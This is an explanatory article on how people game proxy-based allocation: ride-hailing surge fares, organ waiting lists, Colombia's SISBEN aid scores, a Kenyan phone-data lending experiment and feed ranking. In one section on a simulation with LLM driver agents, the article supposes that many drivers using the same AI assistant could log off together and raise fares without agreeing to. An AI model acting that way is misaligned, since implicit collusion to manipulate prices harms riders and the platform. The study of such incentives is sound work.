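Better-designed pay can also make drivers more willing to accept trips. If a surge multiplies the fare by 1.5, it adds $5 to a $10 trip and $20 to a $40 trip, so a driver has a reason to refuse the short trip and hope for a long one. Adding the same amount to both fares weakens that reason. Researchers have also designed fares that vary by place and time so that no driver gains by refusing a trip if the others accept theirs, but this guarantee doesn't necessarily hold when 120 drivers agree on a plan.

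### A simulation with AI drivers

Drivers can manipulate fares only if they have some idea of how the platform sets them. A European Union directive, which member states had to write into law by December 2026, requires platforms to explain to workers the main factors behind automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) tested how drivers might respond if they gave that explanation to an AI assistant.

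The simulation covered one day in Manhattan, with 500 drivers and about 52,000 ride requests sampled from taxi records. An LLM agent made each driver's decisions, with the sole aim of maximising that driver's income. It could accept or refuse rides, move to another area, or accept a payment from the platform to move. In half the runs, the agents also received six paragraphs of rules, in plain language without formulas, on how the platform matched riders with drivers, set fares and decided which drivers to pay to move. These included the rule that in a shortage, having one driver fewer in an area raises the fare there.

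All 500 drivers used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks the most probable of several listed options. In a smaller simulation with ten drivers, Wang and Fielbaum also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a reasoning model from Anthropic. Both models correctly answered every question in a test of the rules.

The platform used one of two policies for moving idle drivers. Under the reactive policy, it paid them to go wherever riders had recently failed to get a car. Under the forecasting policy, it paid them only if it expected the move to earn more in commission than it cost.

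| Result in Manhattan | Reactive policy, rules hidden | Reactive policy, rules disclosed | Forecasting policy, rules hidden | Forecasting policy, rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid moves that drivers accepted | 22% | 75% | 19% | 73% |
| Platform's daily profit | $148,000 | $142,600 | $151,000 | $151,300 |

Disclosing the rules made drivers follow the platform's suggestions much more often, which cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive policy. When the rules were hidden, drivers refused most of the payments but often moved to the same areas anyway, so disclosure led the platform to pay for moves it would have gotten for free. The platform also paid many drivers to move late in the evening, when few riders were left by the time the drivers arrived. Drivers' average income changed by less than 1% under either policy.

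The drivers who accepted these payments did what the platform was paying them to do, so they weren't gaming it. The loss came from a policy that paid for moves of little value.

The simulation didn't test log-offs, because drivers couldn't go offline. They also had only a short summary of their earlier decisions and couldn't talk to each other. Riders accepted every fare, so the simulation left out how riders react to higher fares, which determines whether logging off is profitable.

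The version with ten drivers did let agents hide supply in one way, by refusing rides. A driver who refused dropped out of the count that set the next fare, and the agents were told in the disclosed rules that this could raise it. They almost never refused. A driver who did went to the back of the queue while the others could collect any higher fare, so without a way to coordinate, the agents had little to gain from withholding supply.

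Wang and Fielbaum designed the agents to act as assistants, not to imitate people. Human drivers may ignore the rules, misread them or discuss them with each other, and those at Reagan National had already worked out, without any disclosure, that logging off could raise prices. The results are therefore more relevant to drivers who let software decide for them. When all 500 agents ran on the same model, disclosure made agents in the same area slightly more likely to make the same move at the same time. If many real drivers used the same assistant and it could also switch the app off, they might log off together without agreeing to.

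## Organ transplants: treatment chosen to raise a patient's priority

Ride-hailing drivers who log off are acting for themselves, but a patient who needs an organ depends on a hospital to make the diagnosis, choose the treatment and report the results to the waiting list. The hospital can therefore raise the patient's priority without the patient asking or even knowing.

### How waiting lists measure urgency

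When a donor organ becomes available, software ranks the patients on the waiting list who could receive it. In the United States, a kidney patient's rank depends mainly on waiting time. For livers and hearts, the rules favour patients who are likely to die soon without a transplant.

Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the rules use test results and treatments as proxies. Intensive care can serve as a proxy because it is unpleasant and risky, so doctors normally order it only for very sick patients. Once it also raises a patient's priority, doctors have a second reason to order it, and it becomes a less reliable indicator of how sick the patient is.

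Doctors can raise a patient's priority without lying because the treatment is real, as the rat tails in Hanoi were. They are usually trying to save a patient, but they make other patients, whom they never meet, less likely to get an organ. Kellogg Insight's *When People Game the System, It Helps to Shake It Up* (2025) gives an example. If 100 high-priority patients compete for 50 organs, each has a 50% chance. If doctors move another 50 patients into the group, the chance for each of the original 100 drops to 33%.

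### Liver patients in intensive care

Until early 2002, American patients with chronic liver disease could gain priority by being in intensive care. New rules then replaced this with a score based on three blood tests, which measure how well the liver and kidneys work and how quickly blood clots.

James Schummer, an economist at Northwestern University, told Kellogg Insight that intensive care for liver transplant patients fell by half once it stopped counting toward a patient's priority, and he attributed the fall to gaming. The new priority score also changed who received livers first, and a very sick patient who gets a liver sooner spends less time in intensive care, so the share of earlier stays that were unnecessary may be less than half.

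Differences between regions are stronger evidence. The economist Jason Snyder reported in 2010 that intensive care use fell most in areas with several transplant centres, and found no sign that changes in patients' health explained it. If medical need had been the only reason for these stays, the number of rival centres nearby should have made little difference.

### False records in Germany

Blood tests are harder to influence than a decision to admit someone to intensive care, but hospitals still report the results. One of the three tests measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes creatinine, which would make a patient with failed kidneys look healthier. The score therefore gives dialysis patients the maximum creatinine value.

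Germany used the same kind of score. In summer 2012, it emerged that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that had never taken place, which moved their patients up the list. Auditors later found serious violations at several other hospitals. A court acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case in 2015. By then, Germany had made such falsification a crime.

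This misreporting is the clearest of the three cases. A patient in intensive care may need to be there, but no medical need can justify recording dialysis that didn't happen.

The scandal also seems to have reduced the supply of organs. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, cite an estimate that organ donation fell by 20% to 40%. Germany had about 1,200 deceased donors in 2011 and about 880 in 2013, a drop of 27%. The number had already fallen from about 1,300 in 2010, so the scandal may not explain all of the decline. If lost trust caused even part of it, falsifying liver records also reduced the supply of hearts and kidneys.

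Other bad news may have a similar effect. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that American kidney donations dipped after investigators raised concerns about patient safety.

### Heart-support devices after 2018

In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority levels for adult heart transplant patients with six. The new rules put many patients with a temporary heart-support device in the second-highest level. One such device is the balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery in time with the heartbeat. Patients who relied on drugs alone usually ranked lower.

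The share of heart recipients who had a balloon pump at transplant rose from less than one in ten before the rules changed to more than one in five afterwards. This comparison overstates how much doctors changed their treatment. The new rules gave hearts sooner to patients with these pumps, so their share of recipients would have risen even if doctors had treated patients as before. Patients joining the waiting list are a better test, and balloon pumps became more common among them too.

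The rules very likely caused some of that increase, since patients' hearts did not suddenly get worse in October 2018. But these patients had severe heart failure, and for many of them doctors could reasonably choose drugs, a balloon pump or a long-term implanted pump. The old rules had given more credit for the implanted pump. A doctor could pick whichever reasonable treatment would bring a heart sooner. This is less serious than ordering a useless treatment, but a balloon pump can cause bleeding and infection, and wider use makes it a weaker sign of urgency.

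The problem also predates these rules. *Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2025) cites a 2018 study that found more overtreatment of heart patients in regions with more competing transplant centres.

### Hospitals that act for many patients

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer offer an explanation of why competition matters. In their model, the allocator can see which patients receive intensive treatment but not how sick they are, and decides how many organs to set aside for treated patients.

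Suppose 18 organs are available for 30 high-risk and 60 lower-risk patients. A transplant improves a lower-risk patient's prospects by 4 points, but unneeded treatment worsens them by 2 points if no organ arrives.

If all 18 organs go to treated patients, and only high-risk patients are in treatment, each patient in treatment has a 60% chance of a transplant. A lower-risk patient would accept treatment for a 60% chance of gaining 4 points and a 40% chance of losing 2. Doctors therefore keep moving lower-risk patients into treatment until 54 patients are competing for the 18 organs. Each then has a one in three chance of a transplant, and the expected gain and loss for a lower-risk patient cancel out.

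| How the allocator divides the organs | High-risk patients who get one | Lower-risk patients who get one | Patients treated unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 to treated patients, no gaming | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All 18 to treated patients, with gaming | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| 12 to treated patients, 6 to untreated ones | 12 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the allocator reserves six organs for untreated patients. A lower-risk patient now has a 10% chance of a transplant without treatment, which is just enough to make unneeded treatment not worthwhile. High-risk patients get two more organs than they did when everyone gamed the list. Lower-risk patients get two fewer, but they are better off as a group because none of them has unneeded treatment.

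Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that when each patient's treatment is a separate decision, the best reserve is the smallest one that stops the gaming. A smaller reserve brings the gaming back, and a larger one takes organs from high-risk patients for no benefit.

A hospital with many patients has less reason to game, because each lower-risk patient it moves up competes with its own high-risk patients. Suppose three equal hospitals treat everyone in the example, and high-risk patients who get treatment but no organ end up one point worse off than lower-risk patients in the same position. The allocator can then give nearly 17 of the 18 organs to treated patients without causing gaming. With ten hospitals, it can give them only 13. This fits the evidence on livers and hearts, where gaming seemed worse in areas with more competitors.

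An exception can arise when organs are fairly plentiful and unneeded treatment does little harm. A few large hospitals may then treat lower-risk patients and withhold treatment from some high-risk ones, the reverse of what the allocator wants. If the hospitals expect the treated group to be crowded, they can give their sickest patients better odds by keeping them out of it. In some simulated cases, this reversed arrangement was the best available.

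Schummer calls the model a proof of concept. To choose the right reserve, an allocator would need to know how much unneeded treatment harms patients. It would also have to justify giving organs to healthier people while sicker ones die waiting.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain from faking

Perez-Richet and Skreta study the same problem with a continuous score instead of two groups. They use "falsification" for any wasteful effort to change a score, which covers both false records and unnecessary treatment. A rule is falsification-proof if, for any true score and any higher score that a patient could fake,

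chance of an organ at the faked score − chance at the true score ≤ cost of faking.

The cost is a fraction of what the organ is worth to the patient. It includes any expected penalty.

For example, suppose patients' true scores are spread evenly between 10 and 30, and the allocator has enough organs for the half who score above 20. Each faked point has a downside for the patient equal to a tenth of the organ's value. A cut-off at 20 would work if everyone were honest, but all the patients below it could gain by faking a score of 20. The table compares two alternatives.

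| True score | Cut-off moved to 30: chance of an organ | Cut-off moved to 30: benefit left after the cost of faking | Gradual rule: chance of an organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 24 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| 28 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

If the allocator moves the cut-off to 30, only patients with a true score of 20 or more will find it worth faking the remaining points. The organs all go to the right people, but almost all of those people have to fake points to get them. A patient with a true score of 24 loses 60% of the organ's value by faking the other six points, for instance by undergoing treatment that does more harm than good.

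Under the gradual rule, the chance of getting an organ rises by 10 percentage points for each point of score between 15 and 25. Faking a point therefore brings no net benefit, so everyone can be honest. In return, the allocator accepts some mistakes. One in ten patients who score 24 misses out, and one in ten who score 16 gets an organ.

If each transplant is worth the recipient's true score minus 20, the gradual rule's lower accuracy loses about 8% of the maximum value. But the rule doubles patients' average benefit compared with the cut-off at 30, because nobody bears the burden of faking.

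Perez-Richet and Skreta repeat the comparison under two other assumptions about the cost of faking. Honesty lowers the allocator's benefit by 6.25% in one case and 4.4% in the other, and raises the applicants' benefit by 144% and 209%. These figures are from the points where honesty helps applicants most, and they are based on hypothetical scores and costs, not transplant records. On a real waiting list, even a small loss of accuracy would send some organs to less urgent patients while more urgent ones wait.

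The loss also depends on how difficult or risky it is to falsify data. If a hospital could enter false dialysis records at almost no risk, a falsification-proof rule would have to give nearly everyone the same chance, much like a lottery. Audits and penalties make falsification riskier, so they let the allocator favour the sickest patients more strongly. The allocator can also give less weight to data that claimants can manipulate.

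### Organs offered out of order

Like hospitals, organ procurement organisations are intermediaries. The 56 in the United States recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to hospitals, and the government grades these organisations with proxy metrics.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) grades organ procurement organisations by their donation and transplantation rates. According to JD Supra's *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations*, an organisation in the top quarter on both measures keeps its region, one below the median on either loses its certification, and those in between must compete for their regions. The first grading cycle ran from August 2022 to July 2026. CMS (2026) credits its reforms with raising the number of organisations in the top tier from 15 in 2021 to 30 in 2023.

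A transplanted kidney counts the same towards the transplantation rate whoever receives it, and a discarded kidney adds nothing. An organisation therefore has a reason to offer a kidney to a hospital that will probably accept it, even if other patients rank higher.

Hospitals can decline an organ on a patient's behalf, and regulators judge them on their transplant outcomes. The American Society of Nephrology (ASN) argues that this encourages hospitals to wait for the best kidneys, while recovery organisations want to place as many as possible, including marginal ones. Neergaard (2026), in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant*, describes a patient who learned that hospitals differ in which organs they accept. She flew across the country to a new hospital and received an intestine within weeks.

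Organisations are supposed to skip down the list only rarely, to save an organ that might otherwise go to waste. About 1 in 5 donated organs go unused, usually because nobody finds a recipient in time. But according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, organisations placed about 1 in 45 transplanted organs out of order in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024.

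*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures for kidneys. The third column covers donors whose other kidney went to a patient in the normal order.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of order | Typical (median) position on the list where skipping began | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | CMS adopts the new metrics in December |
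| 2021 | 789 | 66 | Wider sharing of kidneys from March |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | Grading cycle begins in August |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | |

The 2024 total was 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors.

A donor's two kidneys are usually similar in quality, and in these pairs a hospital had accepted one in the normal order, so it is hard to see why the organisation needed to start skipping patients at position 28 to place the other. Patients who received a kidney out of order had typically spent 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years for those who received one in order. They were also more likely to have private insurance.

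The two kidneys aren't always equally easy to place, however. One may have more difficult anatomy, and the second may have spent longer on ice. The study also left out discarded kidneys, so it can't show how many organs were saved by skipping patients. Some out-of-order kidneys were clearly hard to place. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that in 2022 and 2023, hospitals had declined a third of them at least 100 times each.

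Grading probably contributed to the rise, but the timing suggests that it wasn't the only cause. The increase began in 2019, before CMS adopted the metrics. The position where skipping began dropped most sharply in 2021, before the grading cycle started, though organisations already knew it was coming.

Wider sharing of kidneys fits the timing at least as well. In March 2021, the kidney rules began prioritising patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* links the change to more offers and longer placement times for some kidneys. Organisations had also begun to recover more organs that are hard to place, which the metrics encourage.

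Grading alone also can't explain why the share of kidneys placed out of order in 2022 and 2023 ranged from 0% at some organisations to 43% at others, since CMS graded them all in the same way. A better test would compare organisations close to losing their certification with those safely in the top tier. In the interview *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, Yu (2026) called the cause "difficult to tease out" and said that familiar relationships between organisations and hospitals may also play a part.

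It is also unclear whether skipping reduced waste overall. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while skipping became far more common. However, the proportion might have risen faster without skipping.

The practice now seems to be declining. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the rate for all organs fell from 19% in 2024 to 15.2% in June 2025. The US health department launched a public dashboard that August. In April 2026, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the allocation rules, heard that early data showed a further reduction. The board's summary, OPTN (2026), attributes this reduction to closer oversight but doesn't give its size.

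The network is also working on a standard definition of an offer, regular audits and an official fast track for kidneys that are hard to place. CMS has proposed changes to its rules for recovery organisations. In March 2026, it expected to finish the changes late that year and then begin acting against organisations in the lower tiers, whose current agreements expire in January 2027.

The fast track could save kidneys without leaving each organisation to decide when to skip patients. It will also make the figures harder to compare over time, because placements now counted as out of order may later be counted as normal, even if the same patients miss out. Organisations can already affect the count through the codes they enter, and *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* argues that unusual codes hide some of the skipping.

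The government's planned compliance reports should help identify organisations that skip patients early to place good kidneys, even if their overall rates look normal. HRSA's *Sample allocation compliance report* includes the position where skipping began, the number of hospitals that had already received an offer and the quality of the kidneys.

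## Cash aid: applicants who change what the formula measures

Like transplant waiting lists, aid programmes have to rank people by a need that nobody can observe directly. In poor countries many people work for cash or grow their own food, so officials have no payslips or tax returns to check. Many governments instead use a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from traits an interviewer can see or ask about, such as wall material, number of rooms and the adults' schooling. A computer turns the answers into a score, and households on the poor side of a cutoff qualify for aid.

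Suppose a formula gives points for signs of wealth, including 5 for a refrigerator, and accepts households that score 47 or less. A family with a refrigerator and a score of 50 gets nothing. If the family moves the refrigerator to a neighbour's house before the interview, it scores 45 and qualifies. It also scores 45 if it keeps the refrigerator but an official records that it doesn't have one.

### The cliff at 47 points in Colombia

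Colombia began using a proxy means test in the 1990s. Its Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on utilities, housing, education and demographic details such as income per person. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance and, later, benefits such as food for the elderly. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

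In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Without tampering, the number of people at each score should change smoothly, since there is no reason for far more families to score 47 than 48. The number did change smoothly until 1997. Sometime after July of that year, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared exactly at the cutoff, with many more people just below it than just above.

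The drop then grew. As a share of each year's interviewees, it never exceeded 0.08 percentage points from 1994 to 1997, but it reached 0.87 points in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. For comparison, if people were spread evenly over the whole scale, each score would account for about 1% of them.

Camacho and Conover tested explanations other than manipulation for the sharp drop at 47. A recession in 1999 may have made more families poor, but that would have shifted scores generally without creating a drop at the cutoff. They found no such drop when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nor did the formula itself favour scores just below the cutoff, since its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce no jump there.

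### Who lowered the scores

The evidence mainly implicates local officials. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. The cheating was cruder in four municipalities in one state, which recorded whole-number scores that the formula couldn't have produced, all below the cutoff.

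One municipality claimed to have interviewed about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people gave suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

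The motive was probably to win votes. In the six months before an election, the drop at the cutoff was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close. Camacho and Conover found no such link at other times. The drop was smaller in places with more newspaper readers or more community organisations, perhaps because these kept a closer eye on officials. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post later.

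Officials had also used the census for political ends before they knew the formula. Many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to qualify for aid, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. The surges disappeared after 1998, when lowering scores became easier and people had begun to learn that aid depended on the score.

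Some families probably cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But families acting separately could hardly have produced thousands of identical records.

In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. The harm depends on who these people were. In 1993, people who scored exactly 47 had about $49 a month each, not much more than the $36 of those who scored 25 or less, and far below the $682 of those who scored above 75. The insurance therefore still went to poor people if officials mostly helped families just over the cutoff, but it may not have if they rewarded political connections.

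### Rules that anticipate a response

Colombia's formula treated the traits of poor families as fixed, although the prospect of aid gave people a reason to change them. Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification, which means choosing a decision rule in the knowledge that people will respond to it. As Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, describe it, each participant picks the attributes to present that maximise

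payout − cost of changing the attributes.

Applicants who change what the formula measures may spend effort or money, or risk a penalty. A designer who can estimate these burdens can predict how people will respond to any proposed rule and choose the rule that works best after they have responded.

But some participants can game the formula more easily than others, and often nobody knows how easily. Chang and colleagues study American health insurers, which receive more public money when they report more diagnoses. Suppose one insurer reports a condition in 10% of its members when the true rate is 5%, and another reports it in 14% when the true rate is 12%. The first exaggerates more, although its lower reported rate makes it look more honest.

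An auditor who doesn't know the true rates can't measure how willing each insurer is to game the system. Chang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the auditor can still rank insurers by estimating what each would report for the same patients. An aid agency could try the same with municipalities by checking which ones give unusually low scores to similar households.

### A phone app in Kenya

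In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how hard it is for people to change the behaviour a formula relies on, and used the results to build a rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts, battery level and location. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan. Some aid programmes also use phone data to decide who is eligible.

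Each week the app offered participants a payment. In some early weeks everyone received the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. In the last stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if it predicted from a person's phone use that they had a high income. Other versions rewarded people for seeming to be intelligent or to have some other trait.

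The payments for single behaviours revealed how hard each one was to change. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each further change costs a person more than the last. People then keep going until the next change costs as much as it earns, which gives

change in behaviour = payment per action / cost of changing that behaviour.

By this estimate, paying one US cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying a cent per call would lead to only two more calls. The average length of a call hardly changed. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to game as someone at the 10th.

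Björkegren and colleagues then built two rules for guessing income, each using at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule used the patterns from the weeks without incentives. The manipulation-aware rule started from the same data, but the researchers chose its weights to predict income best after people had changed their behaviour in response to the rule.

| Behaviour | Extra actions a week for 1¢ each | Ordinary rule pays | Manipulation-aware rule pays |
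|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395¢ | −0.107¢ |
| Texts received | 27 | 0.065¢ | Not used |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 18 | Not used | −0.121¢ |
| Calls made | 2 | 0.625¢ | 0.542¢ |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so both rules reward calls and deduct money for texts. The manipulation-aware rule keeps most of the reward for calls but makes the deduction for texts almost three-quarters smaller, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

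In the final test, some participants knew only that the app would reward them for seeming to have a high income. Others also saw the exact payment for each behaviour and had a calculator to work out their earnings. The table shows the typical gap between what each person was paid and what they should have received, given their real income or intelligence.

| Typical error | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
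|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income, manipulation-aware rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |
| Income and intelligence, ordinary rule | $4.22 | $4.36 |
| Income and intelligence, manipulation-aware rule | $4.22 | $4.19 |

The two rules performed almost equally well when the formula was hidden. When it was disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule's error was about 5% lower for income, 4% lower for the two traits combined, and 12% lower across all the traits in the experiment.

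These differences are small and uncertain. The income results with the formula disclosed come from only 90 weekly observations of the ordinary rule and 74 of the manipulation-aware rule, and the comparison has no margins of error. The manipulation-aware rule did better with its formula disclosed than Björkegren and colleagues had expected it to do without gaming, which suggests that chance played a part. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule could distinguish rich from poor very well.

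The experiment is more convincing as evidence that an agency can measure gaming costs in advance. The estimates predicted an error of $3.67 for the ordinary rule once people knew the formula, and the actual error was almost exactly that. However, participants gained by looking rich, while aid applicants gain by looking poor, and hiding a refrigerator may be easier than acquiring one. An aid agency would therefore have to measure the costs again for its own applicants.

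Björkegren and colleagues also simulated two simpler remedies. Dropping every behaviour that people can easily change removed useful information along with the risk of gaming. When the ordinary rule was retrained after each round of gaming, it performed nearly as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but then got worse again.

### Why an allocator should rely less on its data

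Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why updating a rule to fit the latest data isn't enough. Their argument depends on people differing in their ability to game the rule. If every household exaggerated its need by $10, an agency could subtract $10 from each claim and lose no information. If some households exaggerate a lot and others very little, the agency can't tell whether a high claim reflects need or skill at gaming. This problem gets worse as payments depend more heavily on the claims.

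In a simple version of their model, b is the amount of aid that a household gets for each extra dollar of measured need:

aid = average need + b × (measured need − average measured need)

measured need = true need + b × skill at exaggerating.

Suppose need and skill are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of $10 across households. The table applies Frankel and Kartik's formula to four choices of b. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between aid and true need.

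| How the agency chooses b | b | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measurements and pays everyone the same | 0 | $10.00 |
| Trusts data from before the programme began | 1 | $10.00 |
| Keeps updating b to fit the latest data | 0.68 | $5.63 |
| Chooses the best b in advance and keeps it | 0.59 | $5.38 |

An agency that trusts the old data does no better than one that ignores the measurements. After a year, the agency that trusted the old data finds that each extra dollar of measured need corresponds to only 50 cents of true need, so it lowers b to 0.5. Households then exaggerate less, and the next year's data support a value of 0.8. The following year's data support 0.61, and the swings shrink until b settles at 0.68, where it matches the data.

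The agency can still do better by setting b below 0.68. At 0.68, payments already fit the data as well as they can, so lowering b slightly makes the fit only a tiny bit worse. But it immediately reduces exaggeration, which makes the measurements more informative. The best balance is at b = 0.59.

Keeping b at 0.59 is difficult because households exaggerate less at that value, and the data would then justify raising it to 0.74. Raising it would bring the exaggeration back, and further updates would return b to 0.68. The agency therefore has to commit to relying on its data less than the data alone would justify.

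In this example, most of the benefit comes from taking gaming into account at all, and commitment reduces the remaining error by only about 4%. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter much more in other cases, particularly when the people with the least need are the best at gaming. Their result can reverse if the allocator wants to reward the ability to game, as an employer might if that skill is useful at work.

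The model covers payments that rise steadily with measured need. A cutoff creates a much stronger incentive for people close to it. In Colombia, dropping from 48 points to 47 could bring health insurance, while dropping from 60 to 50 brought no benefit. Tapering payments would weaken that incentive, as gradual, falsification-proof rules would in organ allocation, though cash is easier to taper than insurance.

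### Should the formula be secret?

As a simpler defence, Colombia wrote a new questionnaire for its second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, and kept the formula secret. In some municipalities, it also restricted interviews before elections.

Secrecy makes it harder for people to challenge mistakes. The Eticas Foundation's *SISBEN welfare indexing leads to exclusionary outcomes* reports that Colombia's Constitutional Court has heard various cases from people who said the index had wrongly classified them. A family that doesn't know how the formula works can't check its score or argue that one of the factors is unfair.

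*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. To game a formula, people must be able to change something it measures, know how that affects the result, and gain more than they give up to make the change. If the formula combines many traits, they may have to change several at once. Some changes are also improvements, as when borrowers who learn how credit scores work start paying their debts on time.

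Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure can be partial. An agency could publish the traits it uses but not their weights, as credit bureaus do. They also warn that decision-makers may have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or a weak proxy.

The cliff in Colombia appeared within months of the formula's release, but this is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first seems. The government had given the formula to the officials who processed the answers, many of whom stood to gain votes from lower scores. Cofone and Strandburg assume that the people being judged can rarely falsify the data themselves. That may have been true of most Colombian families, but the officials could falsify it. The timing isn't a clean test of disclosure either, because families were also learning in those years that they needed a low score.

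Knowing the formula also helped Camacho and Conover expose the cheating, because they used it to find scores that no set of answers could produce. They cite a study that found individuals still manipulated the second census, even though its formula was secret. People don't need the exact weights to guess that they should look poor, and they can tell from the questions what the agency is interested in.

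The Kenyan experiment measures more directly how much disclosing the formula worsens its predictions. For income and intelligence combined, disclosure made the ordinary rule's predictions about 3% worse and had almost no effect on the manipulation-aware rule. Across all traits, it made the ordinary rule's predictions 17% worse and the manipulation-aware rule's 6% worse. Participants who didn't know the formula also seemed to guess badly. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the changes were too small to rule out chance. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's claim that people need fairly detailed information to game a complex rule.

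When more is at stake, people have more reason to find that information themselves. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's secret rule over several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Most aid applicants couldn't do this alone, but a broker or a local politician could do it for thousands of them. The experiment lasted only about 16 weeks and offered small payments, so nobody had much reason to set up such a business.

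Neither study tested the compromise of publishing the traits but not their weights. Kenyan participants saw either the whole formula or none of it, and Colombian officials received all of it. An agency could test the compromise by publishing different amounts of detail in randomly chosen districts and comparing the scores near the cutoff. Someone other than local officials would have to enter the data, or the test would again measure what officials do with the formula instead of what applicants do.

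## Social media feeds: engagement in place of value to users

Social media platforms allocate their users' attention, which is scarce because far more posts are available than people have time to read. Platforms seldom ask users what they value, so they record engagement (clicks, shares and replies) and use it to decide what to show each user next.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system, the program that chooses the posts, predicts how likely a user is to react to each available post in various ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

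score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores get the top places in the feed. A post can move up only if another moves down, whereas a streaming service that pays by play count can give every song a small share of the money.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and pauses of at least two minutes on a tweet. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains that ranking formulas often contain hundreds of further terms. But two kinds of engagement are enough to show how much a post's ranking depends on the weight given to each. Suppose the system predicts how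 100 people would react to a photo of a neighbour's garden and to an insult aimed at a politician.

| Post | Likes | Comments | Score if a comment counts as 1 like | Score if a comment counts as 30 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photo | 20 | 1 | 21 | 50 |
| Insult | 8 | 3 | 11 | 98 |

The insult ranks above the photo once a comment counts for more than six likes. The predictions don't change with the weight, and neither author has gamed the ranking. A platform could defend the heavier weight because writing a comment takes more effort than pressing a button and may show stronger interest, but people also comment to object.

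### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018. Users had been liking, commenting on and resharing posts less, and in December 2017 the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being by showing them more from friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that Facebook also wanted to stop the decline in engagement.

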